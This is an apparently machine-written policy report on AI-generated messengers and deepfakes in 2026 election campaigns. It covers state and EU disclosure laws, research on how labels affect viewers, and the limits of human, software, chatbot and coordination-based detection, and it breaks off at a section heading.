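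In June 2026, the Washington Examiner's *AI deepfake ads invade midterm election campaigns* reported that campaigns used AI "almost exclusively" in attack ads. One example was an ad from the Republican group Citizens for Sanity, in which a fake James Talarico wore a dress and sang a parody of a show tune. The group spent a six-figure sum on the campaign. "Almost exclusively" may be too strong, since Brumfiel found a few months later that many candidates also used AI to improve their own image.

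An attack ad uses AI to alter a messenger the audience already knows. Voters may already have an opinion of Talarico, and an ad that shows him speaking new words tries to change it. An invented nurse has no reputation, so the campaign has to give people a reason to listen to her. Campaigns can also find real nurses who support them, but they usually cannot get an opponent to perform in their ads.

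The risk of exposure differs too. When an ad shows a politician singing in a dress, many viewers will guess that the scene never happened, and the sponsor may want them to laugh at it. If reporters discovered that a candidate's grateful constituent did not exist, their story would be about the candidate's honesty. Zach Parkinson, the Republican National Committee's communications director, told the Times that campaigns should use every available tool, including AI, but that "authenticity is still king".

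But the counts probably exaggerate how far opponents outnumber invented supporters. Wesleyan's researchers find ads by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and looking for visible signs of AI. A famous politician in an impossible scene is easy to notice, and the politician's own campaign has good reason to complain. An ordinary-looking woman talking about grocery prices might draw no complaints or news coverage, and viewers might not suspect that she was made with AI. Wesleyan also sorted its September list by sponsor rather than by who appeared in the ads, so the claim that opponents dominate rests mainly on reporters' descriptions.

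### Views, votes and undiscovered accounts

None of the reports on invented supporters measured whether they changed any votes. One showing of a campaign ad on television has an effect of about 0.015 percentage points, based on Hewitt and colleagues' rough figures. If one view of an avatar's video had the same effect, a post with 500,000 views would win about 75 votes, assuming every view came from a different American voter. Some of the viewers would probably be bots, foreigners or people too young to vote.

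The effect could also be larger. A viewer who sees hundreds of apparently independent supporters may conclude that an opinion is more common than it is, and studies of single ads do not measure this. Many viewers of the pro-Trump avatars probably supported Trump already, so the videos may have affected whether they voted, donated or shared political posts more than which party they preferred. Measuring these effects would require a comparable group of people who had not seen the avatars. TikTok could have created one by hiding the accounts from randomly chosen users, but an outside researcher could not.

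Nor does anyone know how common invented supporters are. The 304 accounts are a minimum, because reporters could count only those they found. There is a standard way to estimate the rest, which ecologists use to count fish in a lake. Two teams search independently and compare their lists:

estimated total = accounts found by team A × accounts found by team B ÷ accounts found by both

If one team found 300 accounts, another found 60, and 20 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 900 (300 × 60 ÷ 20). This method assumes that every account is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Teams searching for the same slogans would tend to find the same accounts, which would make the estimate too low. The published reports do not give the overlap needed, since the Purdue and Alethea figures cover only accounts that the Times had not already counted.

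Better figures would still miss the most competent operators. Many accounts in the pro-Trump network copied one another's captions, reused the same characters and misspelled "president". Someone who made fewer mistakes could have run a similar network without appearing on any of the lists.

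## Disclosure: rules, labels and their tested effects

Most laws on AI in political advertising rely on disclosure labels, which are notices that the content was made or altered with AI. American states have passed such laws quickly since 2024, and a European Union rule took effect in August 2026. The American laws mainly protect politicians from fakes of themselves, so many would not apply to an invented supporter.

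### State laws and the lack of a federal rule

The United States has no federal law on AI-made political ads. By July 2026, 33 states had passed laws on political deepfakes, up from 28 a year earlier, according to Ryan's *49 states have passed at least one deepfake law since 2019* (2026). Deepfakes are realistic AI-made images, audio or video of something that did not happen.

Most of these laws allow a deepfake if it carries a label. California, for example, requires political committees to add the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence", according to *Political Media*, WashU Law's overview of state statutes. Colorado and Washington also require provenance data, which is attached to a file and records how the file was made.

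The law firm Wiley Rein describes other approaches in *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026). Some states, including Maryland and Texas, ban realistic imitations of a person made to deceive voters. Montana and Virginia give people rights over their own face and voice, so a candidate could sue the maker of an AI imitation much as a company can sue over misuse of its trademark. Ryan found that the bans in four states make no exception for labelled deepfakes.

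Many state laws apply only in the last 60 to 120 days before an election. The pro-Trump avatars that The New York Times tracked began posting in January 2026, long before that period began for the November midterms.

### Would the laws cover an invented supporter?

Public Citizen, an advocacy group, defines election deepfakes in its *Tracker* of state laws as AI content that shows a candidate saying or doing things they never did. An invented nurse who praises a real candidate does not fit that definition. The table compares the wording of several state laws and one proposal. Its last column is an interpretation that courts might not share.

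| Law or proposal | When it applies | Would it cover an invented supporter? |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Unauthorised deepfakes of political candidates | No |
| Montana | Use of AI to misrepresent a candidate's position | Only if the supporter misstates a candidate's position |
| Utah (proposed in August 2026) | Realistic AI media made without the consent of a "depicted individual" | Probably not |
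| Oregon | Depictions that a reasonable person would believe show "a real individual" | Possibly |
| California's label law | Political committees' ads that AI generated or substantially altered | Probably |
| New York's synthetic performer law | Commercial ads with a generated performer who is not an identifiable person | Only if the ad sells something |

The Utah proposal, which a state senator set out in Balderree's *Prohibiting AI Election Interference* (2026), depends on consent, which nobody can give or withhold for a person who does not exist. Oregon's wording is harder to interpret. A viewer who mistakes an invented nurse for a real one believes that the ad shows a real individual, so the law may require a label. But the campaign could argue that the law concerns false scenes involving real people.

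Even if a law covered a campaign ad featuring an AI-generated nurse, someone would have to enforce it. In most states, the candidate shown in a deepfake can sue the sponsor, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads*. The nurse isn't real and cannot sue, and the opponent who loses votes because of the ad may not be able to either, because the ad doesn't show them. California lets anyone sue, while in Maryland only the state can act.

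New York has a law specifically on the use of invented people, but it applies to commercial advertising. Croke Fairchild's *New York’s Synthetic Performer Disclosure Law is Now in Effect* (2026) calls it the first state law of its kind. Under the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2025), an advertiser who knowingly uses a synthetic performer must disclose it conspicuously or face a penalty of $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. The law took effect on June 9, 2026, and applies whether or not the ad misleads anyone.

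The profile of one of the AI-generated pro-Trump influencers linked to a shop selling MAGA-themed artwork. If she had advertised the artwork in New York after June 9, the seller would probably have had to label her as AI-generated. That requirement would not have applied if she had only urged people to vote, though New York has a separate election law on deceptive AI media.

### What courts and regulators have done

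Judges have blocked several state laws for restricting political speech. In October 2024, a federal court suspended California's ban on knowingly distributing deceptive AI election content, and a judge struck it down in 2025. The state has appealed. In August 2025, a judge struck down another California law, which put duties on platforms, because federal law shields platforms from liability for what their users post. Laws in Hawaii and Massachusetts are also no longer in effect. The law firm Wiley Rein attributes the rulings in California and Hawaii to the laws' lack of exemptions for satire.

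In September 2026, Judge Susan Watters barred Montana officials from enforcing the state's AI campaign ad law against Dan Bartel, a former Republican legislator, and a political committee whose advertising he coordinates. Lutey reported that the order cleared the way for ads the committee had planned in legislative races (*Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law*, 2026). Ibrahim reported that Watters found the restrictions probably violate the First Amendment (*Montana's anti-deepfakes law just hit a First Amendment roadblock*, 2026).

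The order protects only Bartel and the committee, but other sponsors could make the same argument. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) reports that the law requires disclaimers on negative political ads with AI content. The ruling may therefore threaten label requirements as well as outright bans.

A law requiring labels on invented supporters might raise fewer concerns about satire than a law on deepfakes of politicians, since an invented nurse in a campaign ad usually parodies nobody. But the state would lose its most obvious justification, the harm to a politician whose words someone has faked, and would have to argue that voters need protection from mistaking the invented nurse for a real one.

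Oregon's 2024 disclosure law had its first test in 2026. Jonathan Lockwood, a Republican who ran for Congress, posted unlabelled AI videos of political rivals. One showed Governor Tina Kotek and Representative Janelle Bynum menacing terrified children in an apparent Satanic ritual. It had more than 300,000 views on Facebook by early July, according to VanderHart's *Over-the-top AI campaign ads will test Oregon disclosure law* (2026). The Secretary of State's office began investigating after a complaint from a Democrat running in another district. Lockwood denied breaking the law and pointed out that it exempts satire and parody.

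The case is a poor test of whether the law can stop deception, because few viewers would believe that the governor's eyes glow red. More realistic content may draw no complaint. Oregon was also investigating whether a county commission candidate had used AI-generated images of herself, a case closer to the subtle retouching that could improve a candidate's looks.

In the Lockwood case, a court could impose a fine of up to $10,000. A well-funded campaign may spend hundreds of thousands of dollars running one AI-made ad, so it could treat such a fine as a minor cost.

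### The European rule

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must tell viewers it is AI-made by the time they first see it. Companies that provide AI generators must also mark their output in a form that software can read. Those with systems already on the market had until December 2 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover.

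The Act defines deepfakes as content that resembles "existing persons". In guidelines published in July, the European Commission (2026) interpreted this to include people who could plausibly exist, and listed realistic AI-generated avatars among its examples of persons. Under this interpretation, an invented supporter in a European campaign ad would need a label. But the guidelines are not binding, and a court could read "existing" more literally and exclude invented people.

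The guidelines are less clear about small changes to pictures of real people. Cosmetic adjustments usually do not make a picture a deepfake, but making an actor look younger may. The model built by Peterson and colleagues can make a face look slightly more trustworthy without making it look artificial. Whether such an edit needs a label would depend on how much it affected viewers' judgement of the picture's authenticity. An edit too small to notice might not need a label, even if it improved viewers' opinion of the candidate.

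People who make deepfakes as a hobby are exempt from the label requirement, but those who regularly earn money from them are not. If someone had aimed the pro-Trump avatars at Europeans after August 2026, whether they needed labels could have depended on whether the owner was a spammer living off the accounts or an enthusiast who earned nothing from them.

Article 50 also covers AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. It does not address whether the reporter named as the author exists. The Iranian operatives who invented seven journalists placed their articles with real outlets, where editorial review could have exempted the articles from labelling.

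### How many ads carry a label

The Wesleyan Media Project had found 33 AI-made or AI-enhanced ads by late May 2026, and 48 percent of them carried a disclaimer. By September, its list had grown to 164 ads, and the share with a disclaimer had fallen to 31 percent. If the longer list includes all the earlier ads, about 27 percent of the newer ones carried a disclaimer.

The true share of AI ads with a notice is probably lower than reported, because the project found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers. If campaigns ran 100 AI ads and 20 had a notice, researchers who found all 20 but only 40 of the other 80 would report a labelling rate of 33 percent instead of 20 percent.

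Some ads ran where no law required a label, so these figures don't measure how many sponsors broke the law. Texas bans some deceptive deepfakes, but a bill to require disclosure in political ads failed there in 2025. The Texas Tribune (2026) reviewed five months of Facebook and YouTube ads by candidates for high-profile offices before the state's March primary and found uneven labelling. Ken Paxton's campaign put a notice at the end of a video that showed Senator John Cornyn dancing with Representative Jasmine Crockett. Cornyn's campaign put no notice on a more sophisticated video that showed another rival as a show dog.

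Crockett's own ad ended with a picture of her in a huge crowd of supporters. Google's chatbot Gemini identified the picture as made with Google's AI, though the Tribune could not be completely certain. Crockett's campaign praised the ad's craft but did not say whether it had used AI. The crowd came closer to an invented messenger than the attack ads did, since it was meant to show that people supported Crockett.

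Viewers who scroll away early miss a notice placed at the end. The EU rule requires disclosure by the first exposure, so an end notice on a realistic deepfake would probably come too late. The rule allows more flexible labelling for obvious satire.

Most large social media platforms have their own disclosure rules for political ads, but these do not cover ordinary posts. TikTok also requires users to label realistic AI-generated content, yet the pro-Trump accounts that the Times reviewed did not identify their speakers as artificial. This suggests that a platform rule can fail when the person posting doesn't want to follow it, though the Times review was not a systematic audit.

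### What labels do to viewers

In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether a label changes how viewers see a face or only what they say about it afterwards. They showed 30 people AI-made and real faces labelled "Made with AI", "Made by a human" or not at all, and some of the labels were false. They recorded participants' brain activity with scalp electrodes and tracked their eyes with a camera.

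Participants' brain responses did not clearly differ between AI-made and real faces, but they varied with the label. Any label strengthened a response associated with noticing something unexpected, about a quarter of a second after the picture appeared. A false label also strengthened a slightly later response associated with revising a first impression. A still later response, linked to emotional engagement, did not change. Participants looked at labelled faces in more but shorter glances, without spending longer on them overall.

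Before the laboratory study, the researchers asked 169 people online to rate the AI-made faces, and kept those reliably recognised as synthetic. The study therefore cannot show how a label affects an AI-made face that viewers would otherwise take for a photograph. It also did not measure trust or persuasion, and with 30 people it could have missed small differences.

Mitrevska and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Eiserbeck and colleagues in which people saw real photographs described as either authentic or AI-generated. Believing that a smile was fake largely removed the usual early emotional response to it, but the response to angry faces did not change. If the same applies to video, a label would weaken the effect of a smiling invented supporter more than that of an angry one.

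People may also take the absence of a label as a sign that a speaker is real. When fact-checkers put warnings on only some news items, readers tend to find the others more credible. Since most known AI ads have no label, labelling a few could make the rest more convincing. This effect could be weaker for AI labels, because readers may respond less strongly to a neutral notice about AI than to a warning that a story is disputed.

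### Who pays for an honest label

A campaign that labels its ads may damage its own reputation. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) asked 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain to think of a political issue that mattered to them. Participants then read about a campaign that disagreed with them on that issue and wanted to talk. The researchers randomly varied whether the conversation would be with a human or an AI chatbot, and whether it was meant to inform or persuade.

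The table shows how much each change moved the average answer on a seven-point scale.

| Participants' answers | AI instead of human, US | AI instead of human, UK | Persuade instead of inform, US | Persuade instead of inform, UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | +0.02* | −0.03* | −0.18* | −0.23 |
| Contact is acceptable | −0.58 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.57 |
| Contact has a positive impact | −0.44 | −0.31 | −0.30 | −0.31 |
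| Contact threatens their freedom | +0.19 | +0.27 | +0.87 | +0.79 |
| Would avoid future campaign contact | +0.38 | +0.50 | +0.42 | +0.56 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.55 | +0.48 | +0.38 | +0.40 |

*Not statistically distinguishable from zero.

Using AI worsened participants' view of the organisation by about 0.4 standard deviations in both countries. That is large compared with the effects of campaign ads, but participants only read a short description, without speaking to a chatbot or seeing an ad. They also knew that the campaign disagreed with them on an issue they cared about. Supporters might be more forgiving, and a generated face in a video may bother people less than a chatbot that argues with them.

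People were about as willing to talk to the chatbot as to a human, even though they thought worse of the campaign for using it. Openly persuasive AI also changed people's minds in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. A label may therefore harm the sponsor's reputation without making the message much less persuasive.

Research on disclosure labels is limited. Kuckuk (2025), testifying to Vermont legislators for the National Conference of State Legislatures, said it was unclear whether the labels work. Kuckuk added that their effects are small and depend on the wording, and that the labels may hurt the campaign that uses them. Vermont's law on synthetic media in elections took effect in March 2026.

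Campaigns that disclose their use of AI will do worse than those that hide it if viewers punish disclosure and rarely discover undisclosed use. A randomised test of the same synthetic spokesperson with and without a label could measure that penalty if it recorded voting intentions as well as opinions of the sponsor.

### A label does not reveal why a campaign chose a face

A viewer can learn from a "Made with AI" label that the speaker's face is artificial without learning that the campaign tested 40 faces and showed her the one that did best with women of her age.

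If a campaign films 20 real nurses reading the same script and uses software to choose one for each of five groups of voters, Article 50's deepfake rule would not require a label, because every nurse is real. State deepfake laws would not require one either. A campaign that generates a single nurse and shows her to everyone would need a label in the EU, even though it has not adapted its messenger to any viewer.

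Campaigns have long chosen their messengers without telling viewers how, and viewers don't expect a notice that a focus group preferred a certain actor. Studies of conversations and campaigns' own ad tests also provide only weak evidence that matching speakers to audiences wins many extra votes.

The stronger reason to require disclosure is that the public can no longer compare what different voters see. When a campaign ran one ad on television, reporters and opponents could watch the same speaker as everyone else. If it shows one group a retired soldier and another a young teacher, each making a slightly different promise, people outside the campaign may never see both. Disclosure would let them compare the versions, which would be useful even if neither speaker were unusually persuasive.

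Ads could carry a short notice that the campaign chose the speaker for people like the viewer. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results suggest that viewers might react to it. Telling people that a campaign wanted to persuade them made the contact seem much more threatening to their freedom than telling them that the campaign used AI. But the study did not test a notice about targeting, and such a notice could appear on so many ads that people would stop reading it.

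In the EU, another part of Article 50 already requires anyone who uses software to sort people by age, sex or similar traits based on their faces to inform those people. A bus-stop screen that used a camera to estimate passers-by's ages and picked a speaker to match would need a notice. A party that used similar software to sort photographs of possible recruits would have to tell the recruits, but not the voters who later saw the person it chose. The rule would not cover a campaign that matched speakers to viewers using voter records or browsing history.

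### Sponsors, archives and payments

Naming an ad's sponsor works the same way whether the speaker is real, altered or invented. It can also help voters judge the message, because they learn more from knowing who backs a measure than from seeing a speaker's face. But they learn little about who paid for an ad from a name like Accountability in State Government, the Montana committee in Bartel's case. They also can't tell from a sponsor's name which other speakers the campaign used.

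A public archive could show this if it kept every version of an ad, along with the audience the campaign chose and the people who actually saw it. The records might look like this invented example, in which all three ads use the same script:

| Speaker | Audience the campaign chose | Share of viewers who were women |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse, 34 | All adults | 61% |
| Retired soldier, 66 | All adults | 38% |
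| Teacher, 52 | Women over 50 | 100% |

The campaign chose a female audience only for the teacher. The platform's ad delivery system produced the different audiences for the nurse and the soldier, as in the experiments by Ali and colleagues. An archive would need to record both the target audience and the people reached to show this skew and whether the campaign or the delivery system caused it.

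Nagaraj Rao and Korolova's search of Facebook's ad library for job campaigns that pictured only one sex showed that archives can expose such patterns. An archive would be more useful to reporters, researchers and opponents than to viewers, who are unlikely to look up an ad. Campaigns might object to revealing their strategy while they are still competing, so the platform could delay publishing the audience details until after the election.

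The EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, comes closest to these proposals. Political ads must identify their sponsor and disclose whether targeting or delivery techniques were used to choose their audience. More detailed information about each ad must include the groups targeted and any use of AI in targeting or delivery. The regulation also provides for a public European repository of online political ads.

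These rules, however, concern how a campaign chooses an ad's audience, not its speaker. A campaign could disclose that it had targeted women over 50 without mentioning that it had tested 20 speakers on them first. Tests in private surveys, like those Swayable runs, would also not appear in an archive of published ads.

Meta and Google stopped accepting political ads in the EU around the time the regulation took full effect, citing the difficulty of complying. That leaves European campaigns more dependent on ordinary posts, which ad archives usually don't include.

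Some of those posts come from paid influencers, who are real people and so need no AI label. Requiring them to disclose payments would tell followers that someone had chosen the messenger and paid for the message, but not necessarily who. The American commentators in the RT case could have truthfully reported payments from the company that hired them, and even named its supposed investor, without revealing any link to Russia.

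## Detection: people, software and platforms

If a campaign leaves the disclosure label off a video of a computer-generated nurse, other people have to find out that she is not real. A viewer may notice something odd about her face, software may find signs of AI in the video file, or an investigator may notice that dozens of accounts use the same script.

### Can viewers learn to spot AI faces?

In early experiments with StyleGAN2 faces, untrained viewers did about as well as chance. Later results vary widely. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, by Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, analysed about 287,000 answers from more than 12,500 players of an online quiz, who were right 62 percent of the time and did best on portraits. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that American adults identified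 images from early versions of the generator Midjourney 71 percent of the time. For generators released since 2025, the figure was 54 percent.

In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025), viewers correctly identified 55.8 percent of real portraits and 51.8 percent of AI-generated ones, spending about seven seconds on each. They needed about 15 seconds to do better than chance, a long time to look at a face in a social media feed.

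Newer generators don't always make more convincing faces. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 524 people to judge faces from one of five generators, mixed with real photographs. Before any training, people were right about 57 percent of the time with StyleGAN2, from 2020, and 75 to 82 percent of the time with images made through GPT-5. Many participants said they looked for an overly perfect style, so the attractiveness that generators give faces by default can also help people recognize them as fake.

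The ChatGPT faces in Kramer and colleagues' experiment were much harder to spot, perhaps because the researchers modelled each one on a real photograph, while Guo and colleagues used whatever the generator produced from a written description. How often viewers spot an invented speaker probably depends on how carefully the speaker was made.

Training helps somewhat. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave people a five-minute lesson on typical errors, such as a tooth in the exact middle of the mouth, and let them practise on a few faces with feedback. Ordinary viewers spotted 31 percent of AI faces without the lesson and 51 percent with it. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good at remembering faces, spotted 41 percent without it and 64 percent with it. Ordinary viewers did worse than chance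 without the lesson, and even with it they could not tell AI faces from real ones.

Guo and colleagues compared a general lesson covering all five generators with a shorter one on the generator that participants would be tested on. The table shows the percentage of faces that participants judged correctly, one at a time, before and after each lesson.

| Generator | General lesson | Lesson on that generator |
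|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 56.5 → 67.6 | 58.0 → 68.4 |
| StyleGAN3 | 65.3 → 72.0 | 65.1 → 79.2 |
| GRAM-HD | 72.8 → 77.3 | 70.0 → 83.3 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 88.0 → 81.2 | 89.4 → 97.4 |
| GPT-5 | 75.1 → 75.7 | 82.0 → 93.9 |

The specific lessons worked better, especially for the two newest generators. But a voter scrolling through a feed doesn't know which generator to look out for, so the general lesson is closer to what a public information campaign could offer. When 342 of the participants returned five months later, their accuracy had not fallen significantly.

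Warnings alone seem to help less than practice. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) cites an experiment in which neither raising people's awareness of deepfakes nor paying them for correct answers helped. It also concludes that lists of clues may help little, while practice with feedback can help under some conditions.

### Doubting real people

A lesson that makes people suspicious of AI faces can also make them suspicious of real ones. In the study by Guo and colleagues, three of the five groups got worse at recognising real photographs after the general lesson. In *Training humans for synthetic face image detection*, a study of 184 people, those who received a short lesson improved by less than four percentage points overall, and the lesson appeared to make them worse at identifying real faces.

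*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite after 32 US government analysts took a 30-minute lesson. Half judged one set of images before the lesson and another after it, and the other half saw the sets in reverse order, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could not explain the result. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72 percent, mostly because the analysts got 14 points better at recognising real photographs. With so few participants, the gain on real photographs could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 28 points. The expert teaching the lesson had warned the analysts against relying on any single clue, and professionals may take such a warning more seriously than the public would.

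Nearly all these tests used still pictures. Kamali and colleagues cite research from 2022 suggesting that people are better at spotting deepfake videos, probably because the movement looks wrong. Generators at that time could not yet make videos like those of the pro-Trump avatars.

Mistaken doubts about real footage matter in politics because they help politicians dismiss genuine evidence, a benefit that the law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call the "liar's dividend". If a genuine recording shows a candidate taking a bribe, the candidate can call it AI-generated instead of having to explain it, now that convincing fakes exist. The more suspicious the public has become, the more people will believe the denial.

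Suspicion can also hurt honest people, as when social media users wondered whether the Reform UK candidate Mark Matlock existed. But participants in the training experiments judged only whether pictures were real. The experiments didn't test whether trained viewers were more likely to believe a politician's false denial, so they are only indirect evidence about the liar's dividend.

### Software that inspects the file

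A classifier is a program that learns from a large collection of images labelled as real or AI-made. It finds statistical differences between the two groups, many too subtle for people to see, and uses these differences to score new images. Its operator chooses the score above which it flags an image. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also flags more genuine photographs.

Classifiers can be very accurate on images like those they were trained on, but they do worse on material from the internet. Kamali and colleagues cite a 2025 evaluation on Deepfake-Eval-2024, a collection of fakes that had circulated online, in which the leading open-source detectors had F1 scores between 0.41 and 0.77. F1 combines the share of fakes a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A detector that caught 77 percent of the fakes and was right in 77 percent of its alarms would score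 0.77.

One reason for the drop is that a classifier trained on one type of generator often misses images from other types. Social media services also routinely shrink and compress uploads, which can destroy the fine detail that a classifier needs. The evaluation used material from 2024, so it is weak evidence of how detectors would handle the latest generators.

Provenance data avoids some of this guesswork because the generator marks the file. The mark may be a signed record attached to the file or an invisible watermark. An attached record can be lost when people crop, screenshot or repost an image. A watermark is sturdier because it is part of the picture. In January 2026, the White House posted an altered photograph that showed an arrested activist crying. The Intercept (2026) uploaded the image and a cropped, re-encoded copy to Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini's output indicated that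 both probably contained Google's watermark, SynthID, but it later gave contradictory answers about the same image.

In October 2026, Google opened a public website that checks images and videos for SynthID watermarks. According to *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes* (Novak, 2026), the site recognises only material made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao. A positive result is therefore much more informative than a negative one. Lead Stories (2026), a fact-checking site, calls a watermark a very strong sign of AI use but notes that its absence may only mean that someone used a different tool.

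Even a correct detection can leave people confused about what is fake. Novak tested Gemini with an image of Ken Paxton and Donald Trump standing with Grimace, the purple McDonald's character. Gemini said that someone had added Grimace to a real photograph of the two politicians, but AI had generated the entire image.

California has required large AI companies to mark their output and offer free detection tools since August 2026. Indicator, a publication that covers online deception, tested 13 companies' tools and concluded that the tools needed improvement. Compliance Week reported that some companies had not yet provided a tool.

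### Asking a chatbot

Voters are more likely to have a chatbot than a dedicated detector. In the Philippines, people asked a chatbot to check a viral photograph of a lawmaker caught up in a corruption scandal. Eugenio, Romero and Chopra (2025) reported that it failed to identify the picture as fake, although the same chatbot had generated it.

Chatbots often seem unable to recognise AI-made fakes. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, had chatbots and other AI tools make false election content, such as an image of a person stuffing ballots into a drop box. It then gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked if they were authentic. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that most could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had produced the content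 themselves. The same chatbots had consistently rejected false written claims about elections.

The center repeated the image test after California's law took effect, and the chatbots still failed. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, explains that most chatbots do not look for the digital labels the law requires. A chatbot can describe a picture and judge whether the scene is plausible, but without a tool for reading watermarks it has little more evidence than a human viewer.

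An earlier test by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, supports this explanation. It made 20 videos of false claims with OpenAI's video generator, Sora, and asked three chatbots about them. Grok failed to identify 95 percent of the videos as AI-generated, ChatGPT 92.5 percent and Gemini 78 percent, according to The Decoder. Gemini did recognise all five images that NewsGuard had made with Google's own image generator, though five images are too few to establish an accuracy rate.

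Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave false information about fake content online, both before and after Full Fact published articles on the subject. Chatbots also have trouble with real images. Columbia Journalism Review reported that seven of them often failed at basic fact-checking when the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave them ten pictures by photojournalists. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a speaker is real could therefore end up trusting a fake or doubting a real person.

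### When almost every face is real

Even a much better detector would have trouble finding AI faces across a whole platform. The table shows the results for a million profiles if 1 in 1,000 uses an AI face and the detector catches 95 percent of these but wrongly flags 1 percent of real faces.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 AI faces | 950 | 50 |
| 999,000 real faces | 9,990 | 989,010 |

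The detector would raise about ten false alarms for each AI face it found, and fewer than 9 percent of the flagged profiles would have an AI face. The detector makes few mistakes on any one group, but real faces are so much more common that 1 percent of them outnumbers nearly all the AI faces. The general formula is:

false alarms per true hit = (share of real faces × false alarm rate) ÷ (share of AI faces × detection rate)

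The real share may be even lower. Ricker and colleagues estimated in 2024 that 0.052 percent of some 15 million Twitter profile pictures were AI-generated, or about 7,800 accounts. At that rate, the same detector would raise about 20 false alarms for each true hit, so the researchers used several stages of checks. The estimate is old for this field, and AI faces could be much more common now. It also covers only profile pictures, not invented speakers in videos.

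The same problem affects trained viewers. Kamali and colleagues cite an experiment in which a lesson raised accuracy on AI faces by nearly 20 percentage points and lowered it on real faces by 5. That is a clear improvement on a test with equal numbers of each. But among 100,000 profiles, 100 of them with AI faces, trained viewers would catch about 20 more AI faces and wrongly doubt about 5,000 more real people.

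Detectors are much more useful when investigators already have reason to suspect a group of accounts. If half of those accounts use AI faces, the detector described above would raise only about one false alarm for every 95 true hits.

### Traces across accounts

Investigators can find such groups by examining how accounts behave and linking those with features that independent users would be unlikely to share. Thousands of real people may write "Trump 2026", so the phrase is weak evidence that accounts are connected. The same ungrammatical sentence in several profiles, as with some of the pro-Trump avatars, is much stronger evidence.

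The New York Times connected many of the accounts through their similarities. Besides the shared captions and characters, clusters of accounts had the same profile pictures and sound effects, and several accounts followed one another. The first visible video on nearly all of them was less than a year old. Any one of these similarities might have an innocent explanation, since fans copy slogans and popular sounds spread quickly. Together they are strong evidence that many of the accounts were linked, but they don't show who was behind the accounts.

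Malkamäki, Balinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Disinformation*, recommend examining what accounts post, whether the people behind them are who they appear to be, whether the accounts coordinate, and whether anyone has disclosed this to users. Disclosure matters because campaigners and charities often coordinate openly, and supporters may all post at once after a news event. Anonymity doesn't prove deception either, since people living under repressive governments may need to hide their identity. Malkamäki and colleagues therefore advise investigators to accumulate evidence rather than rely on any single sign.

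Some researchers try to turn such signs into a score. In *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) used four measures to study 353,223 messages about wars and diplomacy from six Telegram channels and nine Reddit communities.

| Signal | What it measures | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Similar meaning (*H*) | How alike a source's messages are in meaning | Raises it |
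| Bursts (*B*) | How unevenly a source spaces its posts | Raises it |
| Repeated phrases (*R*) | How many common three-word phrases it shares with other sources | Raises it |
| Varied vocabulary (*D*) | How many different words it uses in a passage of fixed length | Lowers it |

To measure bursts, they compare the average gap between posts, *μ*, with the standard deviation of the gaps, *σ*:

*B* = (*σ* − *μ*) / (*σ* + *μ*)

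An account that posts exactly once an hour scores −1. An account that posts five videos ten minutes apart every day and is otherwise silent has an average gap of 288 minutes and a standard deviation of 556, so it scores about 0.32. The researchers then rescale each signal to run from 0 to 1 and combine them:

coordination score = (*H* + *B* + *R* − *D*) / 4

IntelSlava, a pro-Russian Telegram channel, ranked first on four of the six topics, with scores between 0.45 and 0.60 out of a possible 0.75. That ranking is plausible for a channel that repeats its messages. But nobody has a reliable list of which sources were coordinating, so the researchers could not calculate how often the score is right.

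The other rankings show how it can mislead. A channel that translates news from the front line in Ukraine came first on Trump's Ukraine diplomacy, largely because it posted in bursts, but it may just have posted more when there was news. Rybar, a pro-Russian channel, had very similar messages but ranked last among the Telegram channels, partly because it writes in Russian and its phrases could not match those of English-language sources. The rescaling also gives the highest source on each signal a 1, even if no sources are coordinating.

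Antonakaki and Ioannidis acknowledge that the score can't show that AI wrote a message. They also acknowledge that one threshold would not suit both platforms, since members of a specialist Reddit forum sound alike without coordinating. The method analyzes only text, so it might have detected the avatars' shared captions but would have missed the same woman in a wheelchair appearing on several accounts.

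### A real person chosen by software

None of these methods can detect that a campaign used AI to choose a real person. If software picks one nurse out of 500 and the campaign films her, the video is genuine. A classifier should not flag it, and provenance data from the camera would confirm that it is authentic. The nurse may post it from an account she has used for years. Viewers who have learned to look for signs of AI might trust her more because they find none.

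Evidence of how a campaign chose its messenger would be in the campaign's own files, such as the list of candidates, the software's scores and the test results. Outsiders would need a leak, a court case or a disclosure rule to see them.

### Platforms, reporters and election offices

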